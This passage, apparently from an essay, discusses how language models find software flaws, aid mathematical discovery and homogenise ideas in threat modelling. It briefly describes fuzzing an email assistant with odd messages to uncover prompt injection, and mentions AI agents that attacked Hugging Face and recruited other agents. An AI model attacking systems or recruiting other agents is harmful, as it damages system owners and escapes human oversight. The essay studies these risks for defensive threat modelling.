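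Models have found flaws that nobody had written about. In 2024 Google's Big Sleep agent found an unreported memory error in SQLite, a widely used database. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine over the network. Both were newly found instances of known classes of flaw. Programmers have known about memory errors for decades, and STRIDE has included denial of service as a category for about 27 years.

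In mathematics, the line between recombination and discovery is harder to draw. In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that AI had more or less autonomously solved problem 728 on a public list of problems posed by Paul Erdős. He knew of no earlier solution, although people had proved similar results by similar methods. Models have become much better at mathematics since then. Someone who needs a proof that is correct and new has little reason to care whether the model found it by recombining old methods.

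Mathematicians and people who look for flaws in code can check a model's ideas easily. A program can verify a formal proof, and a crash shows that something is wrong with the code. The model can therefore try thousands of ideas and keep the few that work. The same approach works for some threats. A model with a test copy of an email assistant could send it thousands of odd messages and record which ones changed the assistant's actions. That search could turn up prompt injection even if the model's training data never mentioned it.

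There is no such test for the two-line reply that would reveal the firm's secret talks with a competitor. The harm depends on facts that aren't in the code or the diagram, and the firm may have good reasons not to give them to the model.

To name a new class of threat, somebody has to find an example and also recognize that several strange results have the same cause and that other systems will have the problem too. The evaluations above don't test this recognition, because a recall score counts only threats that somebody has already listed. A current model would very likely list prompt injection for the email assistant, but its training data includes years of articles on the subject, so its answer is weak evidence of what it would have done in 2021.

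Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recruited others, which was a new threat, but it was people who went through the records and described it.

### Better ideas that resemble one another

A model can affect people's imagination without replacing it. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had about 300 people write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated stories by people who could get up to five ideas from the model as 8.1% more novel than stories by people who had no help. The least creative writers gained the most. But the stories written with the model's ideas were more similar to one another.

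Later work supports this. Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch reanalysed experiments in which ChatGPT had made people's ideas more creative, and reported in 2025 that it had also made them less varied. In one task, people were asked to invent a toy that used a brick and a fan, and nine of those using ChatGPT independently named theirs "Build-a-Breeze Castle". A 2025 meta-analysis of 28 studies by Niklas Holzner, Sebastian Maier and Stefan Feuerriegel found that people with AI help did better creatively by about 0.27 standard deviations, but the diversity of their ideas fell by about 0.86 standard deviations.

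The size of the effect depends partly on how people use the model. In 2024, Meincke, Terwiesch and Mollick found that asking GPT-4 to work through the task in steps made its product ideas nearly as varied as those from groups of students.

None of these experiments was about threats, and the nearest evidence is on estimates of risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compares human experts with a language model that played several experts, and the simulated experts disagreed less than the real ones. This could be genuine agreement, or it could be that one model in several roles gives less varied estimates than several people would. If the second explanation is right, asking Auspex to play a cloud analyst and then a network analyst is a poor substitute for inviting two human analysts with those specialties.

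The results for ThreMoLIA suggest that repeated searches by the same model can miss the same flaws. Two versions of the search, which gave GPT-5 different amounts of documentation, covered 54 and 52 of the 63 flaws in the banking application. Together they covered 58, with 48 covered by both. The capture-recapture formula, which is used to estimate the number of fish in a lake, gives a total of 54 × 52 / 48 = 58.5 flaws. Someone who didn't know the true number would have concluded that almost nothing was left to find, but both versions had missed the same five flaws. Two human teams might also have missed those five if they were hard to find, so a fair comparison would need people to search the same application.

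If a thousand firms ask the same model to list threats to similar email assistants, most may get a better list than they would have written themselves. But if the model's list omits a threat, many of the firms will miss it too, whereas a few of a thousand teams working separately might have found it and warned the others. An attacker can also ask the model for its list and concentrate on threats it omits.

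Making the tools more consistent could make this worse. Shostack recommends a low "temperature", a setting that makes a model's answers vary less, and ThreatForest uses a temperature of zero for almost every step. This helps a firm that wants the same list each time but hinders one looking for different ideas. A team can keep some variety by having members write down the threats they think of before anyone opens the model's list, and by using models from more than one company.
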